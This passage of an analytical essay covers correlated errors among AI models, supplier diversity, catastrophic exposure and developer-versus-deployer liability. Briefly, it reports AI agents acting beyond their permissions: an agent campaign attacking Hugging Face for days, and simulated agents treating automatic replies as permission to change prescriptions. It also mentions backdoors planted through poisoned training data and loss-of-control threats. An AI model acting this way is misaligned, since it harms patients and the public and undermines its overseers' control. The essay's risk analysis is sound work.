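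The table uses their estimates to compare two capable models from different companies with two weaker models from the same company. "Capable" means one standard deviation above average accuracy, and "weaker" means one below. For the leaderboards, each figure is how often two models gave the same wrong answer when both were wrong. In the third data set, 20 models rated 1,800 pairings of CV and job for how well the CV fitted the job, and the figure is the correlation between two models' departures from human ratings.

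| Data set | Capable models, different companies | Weaker models, same company |
|---|---|---|
| Helm questions | 0.74 | 0.54 |
| CV ratings | 0.74 | 0.67 |
| Hugging Face questions | 0.45 | 0.46 |

On Helm, capable models from rival companies are much more alike in their errors than weaker models are. The CV ratings point the same way, but with only 20 models the estimate is rough. In the Hugging Face data, the figures for capable and weaker models are practically equal, and the weaker models' figure would rise to 0.54 if they also shared a basic design. Many frontier developers don't publish their models' designs, so a buyer often cannot tell whether the models it relies on share one.

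Ross and colleagues found a similar pattern in a different task. They asked seven models to trade a single asset in 64 scenarios that varied in prices, trends and analysts' opinions. They removed the part of each model's trades explained by the gap between the asset's price and its true value, then compared what was left. The most capable models behaved most alike, and models from the same company were not detectably more alike than others. But the seven models form only 21 pairs, and each model appears in six of them, so the study could easily have missed a company effect.

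The trading experiment also provides an estimate of the floor in the variance formula. The variance of one model's unexplained behaviour was 0.021. Ross and colleagues estimate that averaging over any number of such models could not reduce the variance below 0.010, which implies a correlation of nearly one half between models.

Nobody has yet shown why capable models converge. They may learn the same patterns from the same web pages, or their developers may train them towards the same kind of answer because human raters everywhere tend to prefer it. Some models also learn from each other's output. Elmecker-Plakolm, Szpruch and colleagues (2026) found in *Exposing Vulnerability Monoculture Through Systemic Adversarial Robustness* that training different open models on text from one "teacher" made their weaknesses more similar, so fewer distinct attacks were needed to affect the whole group.

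If different employers' models judge applicants alike, some people could also be shut out of a whole job market. Kim and colleagues simulated 20 employers who each used a randomly chosen model to rank applicants and interviewed the top quarter. About 20 per cent of applicants got no interview anywhere, compared with the roughly 0.3 per cent expected if the employers' choices were unrelated. Some of this gap is reasonable, because every employer had the same job description and a poorly qualified applicant should do badly everywhere. But an applicant whom one model misjudged could not rely on the next employer's model to correct the mistake.

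### Whether fewer errors outweigh shared ones

For most everyday work, the best models make the fewest mistakes, and firms are better off sharing those few errors than making many different ones.

Suppose 100 hospitals use AI to check for dangerous drug combinations. If each uses a different model, and each model independently misses 5 per cent of combinations, about five hospitals will miss any given combination. If they all use one stronger model that misses 1 per cent, the average falls to one hospital. Patients are safer overall, but all 100 hospitals miss the same 1 per cent of combinations.

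The mistake is also harder to discover when all the hospitals use one model, because their records match. People may notice it only after it has harmed enough patients to show a pattern. If the hospitals used separate models, 95 would flag the combination, and a doctor who moved between hospitals might notice that five did not.

Kim and colleagues' figures cover only the questions that both models got wrong, so they don't show how often such shared errors happen. Two capable models might each be wrong 10 per cent of the time and give the same wrong answer in 74 per cent of their joint errors. They would make the same mistake on only 0.7 per cent of all questions if their errors were independent, but on 7.4 per cent if they always failed on the same questions. Two weaker models that were each wrong 30 per cent of the time, with independent errors and 54 per cent agreement, would make the same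 mistake on 4.9 per cent. The more capable pair could therefore be either much safer than the weaker pair or somewhat more dangerous, and a firm would have to test the models on its own work to find out.

Ross and colleagues' simulated markets show how similar behaviour can be good or bad depending on the information behind it. In each simulation, some traders used the same language model and the rest traded at random. The asset's true value jumped from 100 to 120 and later fell to 90. The traders using the model all reacted correctly and in the same way, so the price followed the true value more closely when they made up a larger share of the traders.

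The researchers then gave every AI trader eight comments per round claiming that the official estimate of the asset's value was 25 to 30 per cent too high. This time, the price became less accurate as the share of AI traders grew. When all the traders used AI, the average error was five to seven times its baseline. Every trade had moved the price in the right direction when the comments were neutral, but with the false comments only 42 per cent of trades did so for Claude Sonnet 4.6, 54 per cent for Claude Haiku 4.5 and 68 per cent for the Gemini model.

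This was a severe test because the comments all agreed, came every round and told the traders to use the lower estimate. Some of the effect may therefore come from models following instructions rather than a shared error of judgement. Each market also contained only one AI model, so the simulations can't show whether mixing suppliers would have been safer. But traders running on different developers' models could plausibly make the same mistake if they read the same false news. A hospital group might face a similar problem if all its models looked up doses in one faulty online reference.

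The manager's reply is strongest where harms add up. As long as staff can deal with each error, a thousand scattered errors in discharge summaries do more damage than a hundred that happen together. The reply is much weaker where simultaneous errors make each other worse, as when hospitals run out of beds at the same time or many banks sell the same asset into a falling market. In those cases, a system with fewer errors on average can still produce a worse disaster.

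### What a second supplier protects against

A second supplier is still valuable, mainly against problems that affect only one developer. In the outage example, it cut the time without any model from about 88 hours a year to 9.5, even with a common cause of failure. It also helps if a developer goes bankrupt, ends a contract or receives a government order that applies only to its models. A customer with a tested alternative from another developer could have kept working through the suspension of Fable 5 without relying on Anthropic.

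A firm that uses two developers' models can also switch if a fault is confined to one of them, such as an update that makes the model mishandle credentials or a backdoor that an attacker planted in its training data. The firm has to notice the fault first, and comparing the two models' answers is one way to find it. But if the backdoor came from a poisoned document on the public web, both models may have been trained on it.

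A second supplier helps much less with errors that come from shared training data. Ghanem points out that switching vendors mostly changes how the model was trained, while the text it learned from usually overlaps. A second supplier also doesn't protect a firm from failures in a shared cloud, a malicious update to a library that connects it to both suppliers, or criminals who attack from outside. It can even add risk, because another company then holds the firm's data and has its own suppliers that attackers could break into, as they did with Mixpanel.

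For shared errors, Ghanem suggests checks that do not depend on a language model. A simple program that rejects any prescription above the maximum dose shares no training data with the model that wrote the prescription. It will catch every overdose of a drug on its list, but no other kind of mistake. A pharmacist can catch more, but only if she forms her own opinion before reading the model's output. Otherwise she may repeat its error.

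A backup that works for one hospital may also fail if every hospital needs it at once. In the example at the start of this section, 70 per cent of hospitals depended on model A, 20 per cent on B and 10 per cent on C. If A failed and all its users switched to B, B's developer would have four and a half times its normal load. Even if those users split between B and C in proportion to the two models' existing shares, both developers would have more than three times their normal load. Each hospital might have tested its backup when demand was normal and found that it worked. To know whether the backups would work when A failed, somebody would have to compare all the hospitals' plans with the developers' spare capacity.

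## When a deployer's exposure amounts to catastrophic risk

If a design studio, a bank and a grid operator all used the same frontier model, a fault in it would do very different amounts of harm at each.

### A simple model of expected loss

A firm's expected yearly loss from an upstream event is

p × q × L.

Here p is the chance in any year that something goes seriously wrong upstream, such as a harmful fault in a widely used model, and q is the chance that the event then reaches this firm or passes through it to other people. L is the resulting loss, which can be either the firm's own or everyone's.

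Suppose a developer releases a faulty update to a model that all three firms use. The studio's agent damages project files, the bank's agent misdirects payments for several days, and the grid operator's agent switches equipment wrongly and blacks out a large region. The numbers in the table are invented for illustration.

| | Design studio | Bank | Grid operator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly chance of the upstream event (p) | 1% | 1% | 1% |
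| Chance that it reaches or passes through the firm (q) | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Loss to the firm | $90,000 | $500 million | $2 billion |
| Loss to everyone, including the firm (L) | $100,000 | $2 billion | $50 billion |
| Expected yearly loss to the firm | $450 | $1 million | $2 million |
| Expected yearly loss to everyone | $500 | $4 million | $50 million |

The three firms differ most in the loss to everyone. The studio tests nothing before it installs the update, so it is five times as likely as the grid operator to be hit, but the harm is 500,000 times smaller. Even if q were off by a factor of ten, the studio's expected loss to everyone would be far below that of the other two. If each firm counted only its own losses, the grid operator's expected loss would be just twice the bank's, and the blackout would look only slightly worse than a payments failure.

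Whether to call a loss catastrophic depends mainly on its size, L, because a small weekly harm can have the same expected yearly cost as a disaster that happens once in a thousand years. By size alone, the bank's and the grid operator's losses both exceed California's $1 billion threshold. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 272 AI experts, uses a much higher threshold. It classifies a financial loss of $100 million to $10 billion as "severe" and one of more than $100 billion as "catastrophic", so a $50 billion blackout falls between the two categories.

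### How likely the upstream events are

The upstream chance is the hardest term to estimate. There is no record of AI catastrophes from which to calculate a rate, so researchers ask people to guess. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* reports a survey from May and June 2026 about the chance of an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or does $100 billion of damage by the end of 2050. The median expert put it at 62 per cent. The median superforecaster, someone with a record of unusually accurate predictions, put it at 70 per cent, and members of the public put it at 35 per cent. If the yearly chance stayed constant, the experts' figure would equal just under 4 per cent a year.

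The same experts thought a global disaster much less likely. They gave a 0.08 per cent chance that AI would cause a catastrophe killing more than a tenth of humanity by 2030 if AI progress is slow, and 1 per cent if it is rapid. By 2100 the figures rise to 2 and 10 per cent.

Saeri and colleagues' panel was far more pessimistic. Over three rounds in late 2025, its members gave estimates, read each other's anonymous reasons and could revise their answers. They put the chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from AI-enabled weapons and cyberattacks at 21 per cent, or 12 per cent if governments and companies take practical, cost-effective precautions. Without those precautions, the chance was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks in the survey, and well above that for several. If the 18 risks were independent, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be more than 90 per cent, but Saeri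 and colleagues warn against treating them as independent because the outcomes are probably correlated.

At just under 4 per cent a year, the chance of the Forecasting Research Institute's event, with its threshold of 50 deaths or $100 billion, would be about 18 per cent over five years. Saeri and colleagues' panel gave a slightly higher figure for weapons and cyberattacks alone, which is odd because its threshold was more than a million deaths or $100 billion. Part of the explanation is that the panel was asked about harm that could build up over five years, including damage to democracy and privacy. The panellists were also specialists in AI risk, some of them self-nominated, and few had a record as forecasters.

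Estimates for engineered epidemics are yearly, so they fit the model more easily. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity estimated the chance of a human-caused epidemic with more than 100,000 deaths. Their median estimate was 0.3 per cent a year, rising to 1.5 per cent if AI matched a top team of virologists at solving laboratory problems. Most did not expect that until after 2030, but OpenAI's o3 had already done it by April 2025. *Dual Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* estimates that if AI made certain skills much more common, the yearly chance of an epidemic started by a lone attacker might rise from 0.15 to 1.0 per cent. This increase amounts to 12,000 extra expected deaths a year, or about $100 billion, which implies that the average such epidemic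 would kill about 1.4 million people.

*International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) reports only that experts disagree widely about the likelihood of loss of control, in which AI systems escape human control and regaining it is extremely costly or impossible. Some consider it implausible, while others think human extinction is a realistic outcome. The report, published in February, concluded that AI agents could not yet work independently for as long as such a scenario would require. In July, OpenAI's agents kept up their attack on Hugging Face for three days. OpenAI could still stop them, so this was far from permanent loss of control, but the attack makes the February assessment look dated.

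A 2023 survey asked AI researchers for the probability that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power. Their answers ranged from 0 to 100 per cent, with a median of 5 per cent and a mean of 16.2 per cent (*Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*, 2026). AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton called a 10 per cent chance within a decade "not an unreasonable estimate" but also said that "nobody knows how to estimate it" (International Business Times, *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*). Estimates from language models vary much less. Researchers put the survey question to 241 models, and nine-tenths of the estimates lay between 3.5 and 15.8 per cent (*Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%*, 2026). But models trained on much the same text tend to share their errors, so this agreement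 is poor evidence that the estimates are right.

None of these numbers is reliable enough to enter in a company's accounts as a measured risk. Small changes to a question can produce very different answers. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which two ways of asking when AI could do people's jobs gave median dates more than 69 years apart. Events rarely show which estimate was right, either. Forecasters at the RAND Forecasting Initiative gave a 4 per cent chance that a state would use AI to disrupt a G20 country's critical infrastructure before July 2026. It didn't happen, but that would also have been the most likely outcome if the true chance had been 1 or 20 per cent.

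The studio, the bank and the grid operator all face the same upstream chance, p, so uncertainty about it doesn't change their ranking. But if p were 0.1 per cent instead of 1 per cent, the grid operator's expected harm to everyone would fall from $50 million a year to $5 million, and some precautions would no longer be worth their cost.

### Reasons to call the exposure catastrophic

A firm is exposed to catastrophic AI risk as a bystander, because an engineered epidemic or an attack on a shared payment processor would affect it whether or not it used AI. A company that says this risk concerns only developers is therefore wrong about who would suffer. But the studio is exposed in the same way as the café next door, so this exposure doesn't show that a firm's use of AI contributes to a catastrophe.

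Some firms can contribute a great deal to catastrophic risk because they control systems on which lives depend. Bengio and colleagues write that the risk from loss of control depends partly on how critical the connected systems are, what the AI can reach, and what it has permission to do. They count energy grids and financial systems as critical. The same features matter for ordinary faults, as they did with the hospital's medication lists. A model that can send switching commands to a grid is therefore far more dangerous than one that only drafts maintenance reports.

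Forecasts offer some support for this. When the Forecasting Research Institute asked how a major AI-driven event would happen, the most common answers were errors that AI introduces into critical infrastructure, and cyberattacks. An infrastructure error would happen at the organisation that runs the infrastructure, which usually will not have trained the model. According to Bengio and colleagues, no current technique makes AI systems reliable enough for critical uses, and competition may push deployers to cut back on slow or expensive safeguards.

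If no language model controls a substation, and protective equipment would disconnect a dangerous line anyway, then q is close to zero and the exposure is small. A grid engineer could reply that this is already the case at any sensible operator, but it has to remain true each time the operator adds a feature or a permission. The argument that exposure is a channel for catastrophic risk therefore applies only to the minority of firms that run critical systems, and only to uses that can affect those systems. The grid operator's marketing department has roughly the same exposure as the design studio.

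If 100,000 studios like this one used the same model, the faulty update would damage files at about half of them and cost $5 billion in total, far more than the bank's failure. That would be catastrophic for an insurer or a government that had to deal with all the studios at once. But it would be misleading to call it a catastrophic risk for each studio, because the owner could recover from the loss with a good backup.

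### Reasons to doubt the label

One objection is that the catastrophe would usually happen even without this firm. On this view, a firm's responsibility depends on how much its use of the model adds to the expected harm. That amount is zero for a bystander and practically zero for the studio as a customer, apart from harm to its own files. The objection fails for the grid operator in the table, because the operator's own agent causes the blackout. If the operator had not allowed the agent to switch equipment, the update would still have been faulty, but it would not have caused a blackout.

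The argument is hardest to apply when many firms each contribute a little. Suppose many firms each use the same AI agent to run the heating in one building, and a fault turns every heater to full power at the same moment. The grid can absorb the surge from 2,999 buildings, but a 3,000th causes a blackout that does $6 billion of harm. If 5,000 firms use the agent, one firm dropping out would not prevent the blackout, because the other 4,999 would still cause it.

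But a firm rarely knows how many others use the same agent. If any number from 0 to 5,999 is equally likely, there is a 1 in 6,000 chance that exactly 2,999 others use it and that this firm's building makes the difference. One six-thousandth of $6 billion is $1 million. If the fault has a 1 in 100 chance of occurring each year, the firm adds $10,000 a year to the expected loss, which could be more than the agent saves on heating.

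The result depends on what the firm knows. If it is certain that thousands more buildings are involved than a blackout requires, its own contribution is close to nothing. But the same reasoning applies to each of the 5,000 firms, and if they all follow it, the blackout still happens. Requiring every agent to wait a random number of minutes before changing the heating could prevent the blackout, although no firm could prevent it by waiting alone. The marginal-contribution argument is therefore a fair guide to what one small firm can accomplish, but a poor reason for having no rule.

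A related objection is that the decisive controls lie upstream of deployers. Saeri and colleagues argue that for harms such as AI-enabled weapons, deployers would act too late or on too small a scale to prevent the worst outcomes. This seems right for a weapon that somebody designs with a model, since neither the studio nor the bank has any part in it. But they did not ask their panel which precautions would work, so this is their interpretation of the results. The argument also applies much less well to infrastructure errors, because an operator can block a switching command that the developer never sees.

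Even for biological weapons, some of the important controls belong to companies that don't train frontier models. The Forecasting Research Institute asked experts to imagine that AI had enabled half of non-experts to make influenza virus. Their median estimate of the yearly risk of a large epidemic rose from 0.3 to 1.25 per cent. It fell to 0.4 per cent if developers also kept their models' weights private and made their safeguards harder to bypass, and companies that sell synthetic DNA had to screen customers and orders. A DNA supplier that uses a frontier model to process its orders is a deployer, and it would have a much larger role in preventing an epidemic than most deployers.

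Sceptics also point out that firms already plan for interruptions. A tested backup would restore the studio's files whether an AI agent, a burglar or a burst pipe destroyed the originals. Continuity planning covers most of what an ordinary firm can do about its exposure as a customer, and much of what it can do as a bystander. The bank needs more, because restoring its own systems won't immediately return money that has gone to the wrong people. The grid operator's ordinary plan for restoring power is part of preventing a catastrophe. It largely determines how big L becomes, because a six-hour blackout does much less harm than a six-day one.

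The word "catastrophic" may also distract from much more likely harms. Americans reported nearly $21 billion in losses from cyber-enabled crime to the FBI in 2025. The Forecasting Research Institute's median expert expected losses of $46 billion in 2031 if AI progress is slow and $70 billion if it is rapid, partly because deepfakes and personalised messages make fraud easier. If the studio's owner has one afternoon a year for AI risk, she should spend it learning to check unexpected payment requests, because studying engineered viruses would not make her safer.

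However, a less likely harm can be the larger one. The estimate of $100 billion a year for additional bioterrorism is nearly five times the FBI's figure, even though in most years no such epidemic would happen. The estimate rests on a hypothetical increase in AI's abilities and could easily be wrong by a factor of ten. But it shows why a government can't set its priorities by frequency alone, and neither can a grid operator that has many small faults and one possible disaster. The objection about distraction holds for most firms, because their worst case is modest.

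### What a firm's own accounts leave out

The grid operator in the table is worth $2 billion, and the yearly chance of the blackout is 1 in 1,000 (1 per cent times 10 per cent). The blackout would cause $50 billion of harm, so the expected loss to society is $50 million a year. But the operator cannot lose more than it is worth, so its expected loss is at most $2 million a year. People and businesses in the region bear the remaining expected loss of at least $48 million a year.

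Suppose a safety measure would cost the operator $5 million a year and halve the chance of the blackout. It would save society $25 million a year but save the operator only $1 million. If the directors considered only the company's own finances, they would reject it.

The operator has even less reason to limit the damage once a blackout would do enough to bankrupt it. Suppose it could divide its network so that a blackout did $5 billion of harm instead of $50 billion. Society's expected loss would fall by $45 million a year, but the operator's would stay the same, because either blackout would cost it everything it has.

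The operator can't rely on past results to correct the mistake. If the blackout has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening each year, the operator has a 99 per cent chance of getting through ten years without one. If it cut its safety spending, it would probably report higher profits for those ten years, and its accounts would look like those of a well-managed company.

The studio does not have this problem, because it bears $90,000 of the $100,000 loss. The gap between a firm's own loss and the loss to society is widest at firms that can do the most harm relative to their own value, so accounts understate exposure most at the firms where it is catastrophic.

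This calculation assumes that directors care only about money, but many also care about the people they serve, and regulators can order a grid operator to take precautions that cost more than they save it. Saeri and colleagues describe a similar problem among developers, where a company that slows down for safety loses ground to competitors while most of the benefit goes to others. A deployer that spends months testing an agent may also lose business to a rival that does not. Liability rules could make the grid operator pay for more of the harm, but a court cannot collect $50 billion from a company worth $2 billion.

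## Arguments for placing responsibility on developers, deployers or both

A grid operator may stand to lose too little from a blackout to guard against it properly, so lawmakers and courts have to decide which precautions to require and who pays if those precautions fail. They could put the burden on the developer that trained the model, on the operator that let the model control its switches, or on both. People who disagree about this often mean different things by "responsibility".

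### Duty, liability and blame

A duty to take precautions applies before harm occurs. Liability is an obligation to pay for harm afterwards, and moral blame is a judgement that somebody acted badly. *The Conflict Between Explainable and Accountable Decision-Making Algorithms* (2022) describes accountability as a way of connecting all three, in which a body such as a regulator questions a firm about its conduct and can punish it.

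Suppose a hospital's AI agent deletes the evening doses of 40 patients. The hospital had a duty to test the agent before letting it edit every record. Strict liability makes a firm pay for the harm it causes, however careful it was. Under that rule, the hospital would owe the patients compensation even if it had tested the agent thoroughly. Most of the blame might belong to one manager who ignored a pharmacist's warning.

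Some compensation schemes pay without blaming anyone. *Where Intention Goes, Responsibility Flows* (Hilbert, 2026) reports that the US vaccine injury fund, which is funded by a tax on each dose, makes roughly 60 per cent of its awards through settlements in which the government does not find that the vaccine caused the injury.

Blame also tends to fall on whoever acted last. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) notes that current rules expose the supervisor who approves an AI system's final step to blame, but not the designer of the component that caused the error. A pharmacist who approves a wrong change after hundreds of correct ones may face discipline, although she did not train the model or set the pace of her work. A regulator can learn little from her mistake about which firm could most easily have prevented the harm, so the argument between developers and deployers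 is mostly about duties and liability.

### The case for developers

The developer chooses the data and goals of training, and Hilbert calls these choices "the deeper and often more causally significant layer". Customers also cannot run tests that need direct access to the model. A correction in training protects every customer at once. If a model confuses morning and evening prescriptions, its developer can fix the fault once. Otherwise, 600 hospitals would each have to find the fault and work around it, and some would fail.

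Market pressure may not be enough to make the developer do this work. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) models one AI provider that sells to several competing firms. The provider decides how much to spend on safety, then negotiates a fee with each firm. Each firm can then pay for extra safety training that benefits only itself.

The provider may spend too little on safety because it isn't paid for all the benefits its spending creates. For example, suppose safety work costs $8 million and saves ten customers $1 million each. If negotiations split the savings equally between the provider and its customers, the provider recovers only $5 million, so it doesn't do the work, even though the work is worth $10 million. In Tsoy's model, competition generally pushes customers to spend more on safety than would maximise the industry's combined profit. A legal minimum for safety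 raises investment, but a strict one cuts profits and could drive the provider out of the market.

Tsoy's results are theoretical. They cover everyday errors, such as a travel agency's chatbot giving bad legal advice, and exclude catastrophic risks. The provider's incentive could be even weaker for catastrophic risks, because most of the harm would fall on people who are not its customers and have no part in negotiating the fee.

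Cobbe, Veale and Singh (2023), in *Understanding accountability in algorithmic supply chains*, make a narrower argument for giving developers duties. Under the EU's draft AI Act, a firm that used a model for a purpose its developer had not intended could have become responsible for how the developer had trained and tested the model. Cobbe and colleagues argued that such a firm could never comply and might simply pretend to, while the developer, which could comply, would have no obligations. The final Act gives developers of general-purpose models their own duties.

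None of this shows that developers should be responsible for everything. In the earlier medication example, the hospital increased the expected harm 4,000-fold through the permissions it gave the agent. The model's developer did not make that choice and might not have been able to see it. A developer that had to pay for the harm caused by every such choice might reasonably stop selling to hospitals.

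### The case for deployers

A hospital knows which patients an agent will affect, decides what the agent may do, and gains from the time the agent saves. It also decides whether to use an agent. Suppose that each year an agent saves the hospital $200,000 but does $300,000 of harm to patients. If the hospital has to pay for the harm, it will switch the agent off, but if the developer pays, the hospital will keep it running.

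Employers already work under a similar rule. A hospital is liable for the mistakes of nurses who trained elsewhere, so an injured patient can sue it without finding out which college taught the nurse. If the hospital were also responsible for its AI agent, the patient wouldn't have to search through vendors, cloud providers and developers.

In *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI*, Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) defend a moderate version of this position. They found that most UK and EU regulation already places its duties on the firm that uses the AI. They would keep that firm as the main responsible party but also consider its suppliers. They suggest that, for now, an AI system should be required to perform at least as well as a human would in the same situation. Judges and expert witnesses could apply this standard without understanding the model, because they already know what to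 expect from a competent person.

The same study also contains the best argument against relying on deployers alone. An agent is less predictable than an employee. The deployer may also not know about a risk because its suppliers keep the information confidential or don't know about it themselves. Deployers therefore end up liable for "risks they cannot understand or control".

Some risks also arise only when several firms' choices combine. A developer might train a model to finish tasks without asking needless questions, a vendor might have its software answer routine questions automatically, and a hospital might let the agent work overnight. Each choice is reasonable on its own, but together they could lead the agent to treat an automatic reply as permission to change a prescription, much as Astra did in the AI Security Institute's simulations. Microsoft funded the project behind Reed and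 colleagues' work, but a proposal to extend regulation to suppliers like Microsoft does not obviously serve the company's interests.

### The case for sharing

Barrett, Newman and colleagues (2025), a team led from the University of California, Berkeley, propose a rule for dividing safety tasks in their *AI Risk-Management Standards Profile for General-Purpose AI (GPAI) and Foundation Models*. Under their rule, an organisation should take on a task if it has enough information or capability to act constructively, or could develop that capability. It should also take on the task if its information or capability is substantially greater than that of others in the AI supply chain.

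Under this rule, developers handle tests that require the model or its training data, guard against foreseeable misuse, and tell customers about known limits and incidents. Deployers manage the risks of their own setting. They use the information developers provide, ask for more when they need it, and report serious faults and near misses that could affect other customers. A firm that trains a model further should consider following the developers' guidance for whatever it substantially changes.

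The phrase about developing a capability stops firms from benefiting from ignorance. A hospital that never asked its vendor which model it was using can't excuse itself by saying it didn't know, because it could have asked.

The profile is voluntary, and its rule for dividing tasks doesn't settle who pays when something goes wrong. *Delegation Rights* (2026) suggests one way to divide responsibility for agents that act on someone's account. The agent's provider would be responsible for actions outside the agent's authorised scope, missing logs and misleading safety claims. The account holder would be responsible for deliberate misuse, fraudulent instructions and knowingly overriding required warnings. But the list does not clearly cover a hospital that ignored no warnings but carelessly gave an agent too much access, and carelessness is probably much more common than fraud.

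The firm best able to compensate people for a harm may not be the one best able to correct it. *Recourse, Repair, Reparation, & Prevention* (Hopkins, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between stopping a harm, correcting it, compensating for it and preventing it. After the medication error, the hospital can switch off the agent and restore the records within hours, but only the developer can retrain the model. The patients also need compensation, which the hospital may not be able to afford.

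### How economists compare liability rules

Economists judge a liability rule by adding the cost of precautions to the expected cost of accidents. The best rule minimizes the total, which usually means accepting some accidents. One principle, associated with the legal scholar Guido Calabresi and his 1970 book on accidents, is that the party that can prevent the harm most cheaply, the "least-cost avoider", should pay for it.

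Placing responsibility on one party works well when only that party can do much to prevent the harm. For example, only the developer can retrain a model to remove a backdoor, and only a hospital using the model can decide that its agent should never edit prescriptions. But *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* warns that if several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that faces no liability will tend to invest too little in preventing it.

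The following example is adapted from Shavell's *Economic Analysis of Accident Law* (2002). An accident would do 100 of harm to a patient, who cannot prevent it. Taking care would cost the developer 3 and the deployer 2.

| Who takes care | Cost of care | Chance of harm | Expected harm | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 10% | 10 | 10 |
| Developer only | 3 | 5% | 5 | 8 |
| Deployer only | 2 | 6% | 6 | 8 |
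| Both | 5 | 1% | 1 | 6 |

The deployer's care costs less, but the developer's prevents more harm, and the total cost is 8 whichever firm takes care alone. The two firms therefore tie as the least-cost avoider, and relying on either one would cost 2 more than having both take care.

If neither firm is liable, neither has a financial reason to take care, and the total cost of care and expected harm is 10. If only the developer is liable, it takes care, because paying 3 for care and an expected 5 in damages is less than paying an expected 10 in damages without care. The deployer doesn't spend 2 on care because it will never have to pay damages, so the total is 8. If only the deployer is liable, it pays 2 for care and an expected 6 in damages, the developer takes no care, and the total is again 8.

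Splitting the damages equally would not solve the problem. The developer's care always reduces the expected harm by 5, so a developer that pays half the damages would save 2.5 by taking care that costs it 3. It therefore takes no care, and the total is at least 8. No other fixed split works either, because the developer has a reason to take care only if it pays at least 60 per cent of the damages, and the deployer only if it pays at least half.

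Making each firm's liability depend on how careful it was gives both firms a reason to take care. Suppose the developer is liable unless the deployer was negligent, in which case the deployer pays instead. If the developer takes care, a careless deployer can expect to pay 5 in damages, so it prefers to spend 2 on care. If the developer is careless, the deployer has even more reason to take care, because it would otherwise expect to pay 10. The developer can therefore expect the deployer to be careful. Spending 3 on its own care then reduces the developer's expected damages from 6 to 1, so it takes care too. The total cost is 6, made up of 5 spent on care and 1 in expected damages.

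In Shavell's version, the second party is the victim, and a careless victim bears the loss. Here a careless deployer has to bear it. If the patient bore it instead, the deployer would pay nothing for being careless, and the developer could escape liability by pointing to the deployer's carelessness. Neither would take care, and the total would be 10.

A rule that makes the deployer liable unless the developer was negligent would also reach 6, so the example doesn't show who should pay for accidents that happen when both were careful. Shavell offers one reason to choose the developer. A firm that pays for all accidents has a reason to take every worthwhile precaution, including those a court cannot observe, while a firm that pays only when negligent has a reason to take only those a court will check. A judge can probably assess a hospital's permissions more easily than thousands of small decisions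 in training. But if the developer pays for the remaining accidents, the hospital has less reason to ask whether it should use the agent.

Most developers also serve many deployers. If the developer's precaution still costs 3 in total but protects 100 deployers, it prevents 500 of expected harm. Care by all 100 deployers costs 200 and prevents 400. The developer's precaution prevents far more harm relative to its cost, but the deployers' care is still worth its cost.

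### What the example assumes

In this example, both firms know the risks and care only about their expected costs, and courts can tell how careful each firm was and should have been. Every injured patient also sues and receives full compensation, which is unlikely in practice when harm is hard to notice. If only half of patients sued, the developer's care would save it 2.5 in damages and cost 3, so it would stop taking care.

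Courts would also struggle to set the right standard for a deployer without understanding what its developer could do to reduce the risk. Shavell points out that the best level of care for one party generally depends on the other's costs and ability to reduce the risk. For example, a hospital should check every drug change if its model often confuses prescriptions, but may need only spot checks if the developer has fixed the problem.

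The example also assumes that the two firms do not bargain. Suppose only the developer is liable and it takes care. If the deployer took care too, the developer's expected damages would fall from 5 to 1. The developer could therefore offer a discount of 3 to deployers that follow its safety rules. The discount would more than cover the deployer's cost of 2, both firms would gain, and the total would fall to 6. Bargaining can therefore make the legal rule matter less. Tsoy similarly finds that making the provider liable for accidents leaves the results much the same.

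The developer would have to check that its customers followed the rules. It often has no contract with a hospital that uses its model through a vendor, so it may have no price to discount. Where contracts exist, they may cap what either firm has to pay.

### Harm larger than a firm's assets

A firm cannot pay more than it has, which Shavell calls the judgment-proof problem. If the deployer in the example has assets of only 15, its expected payment for being careless is at most 10 per cent of 15, or 1.5. That is less than the 2 it would spend on care, so it takes no care.

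The rule that worked best before now gives the worst result, because the deployer's negligence frees the developer from liability and so leaves it no reason to take care either. The total rises to 10, and an injured patient recovers at most 15 of the 100 lost. Making only the developer liable would give a total of 8. Lawmakers could reach the same total by making the developer pay whatever a negligent deployer cannot. The developer would then expect to pay 8.5 without care and 4.25 with it, so it would spend 3 on care.

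This is a strong argument for developer liability where deployers are small, but a large enough catastrophe could bankrupt both firms. The $50 billion blackout, which the grid operator could not pay for, would also use up more than half the $81 billion that Anthropic raised when it listed its shares. Lawmakers therefore cannot rely on the threat of damages alone to prevent the largest harms. They also need duties that apply before anything goes wrong, such as a rule that a grid operator must pass an independent test before connecting an agent to its switches.

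### Dividing the loss after an accident

Hilbert proposes dividing liability by tracing the human choices behind an AI system, from the goals of training to the monitoring of the finished product. A court would ask whether a choice belonged to a particular party, whether it foreseeably caused the harm, and how much of the liability that party should bear. The more a party knew or should have known about the kind of harm that occurred, the more it would owe.

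In the medication example, a developer that knew its model confused prescriptions and told nobody would owe much more than one that had given a clear warning. A hospital that ignored such a warning would bear more of the loss. However, a developer could protect itself by publishing hundreds of warnings, including many that no hospital could realistically act on.

Hilbert's questions help to rank the parties but do not produce percentages. The economic example does produce them, because the effects of each firm's care add up. If both firms were careless, care by the developer would have removed 5 percentage points of the risk and care by the deployer 4, so a court could assign the developer 56 per cent of the loss and the deployer 44 per cent.

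The calculation fails if either firm alone could have prevented almost all the harm. Suppose a filter at the developer or an identical one at the hospital would have reduced the chance of harm from 10 per cent to 1 per cent, and neither firm installed one. Each firm could have removed nine-tenths of the risk, so their shares would add up to 180 per cent.

Hilbert recommends joint and several liability when a court cannot divide the harm among the responsible firms. An injured person could then collect the full amount from any one of them. This protects the patient, but a wealthy developer may have to pay for a bankrupt deployer's carelessness. Hilbert also suggests learning from the US Superfund programme for cleaning up pollution, which places the burden of proof on the firms that contributed to it. A similar rule for AI would help patients, because the developer, vendor and hospital hold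 the records that could show what went wrong.

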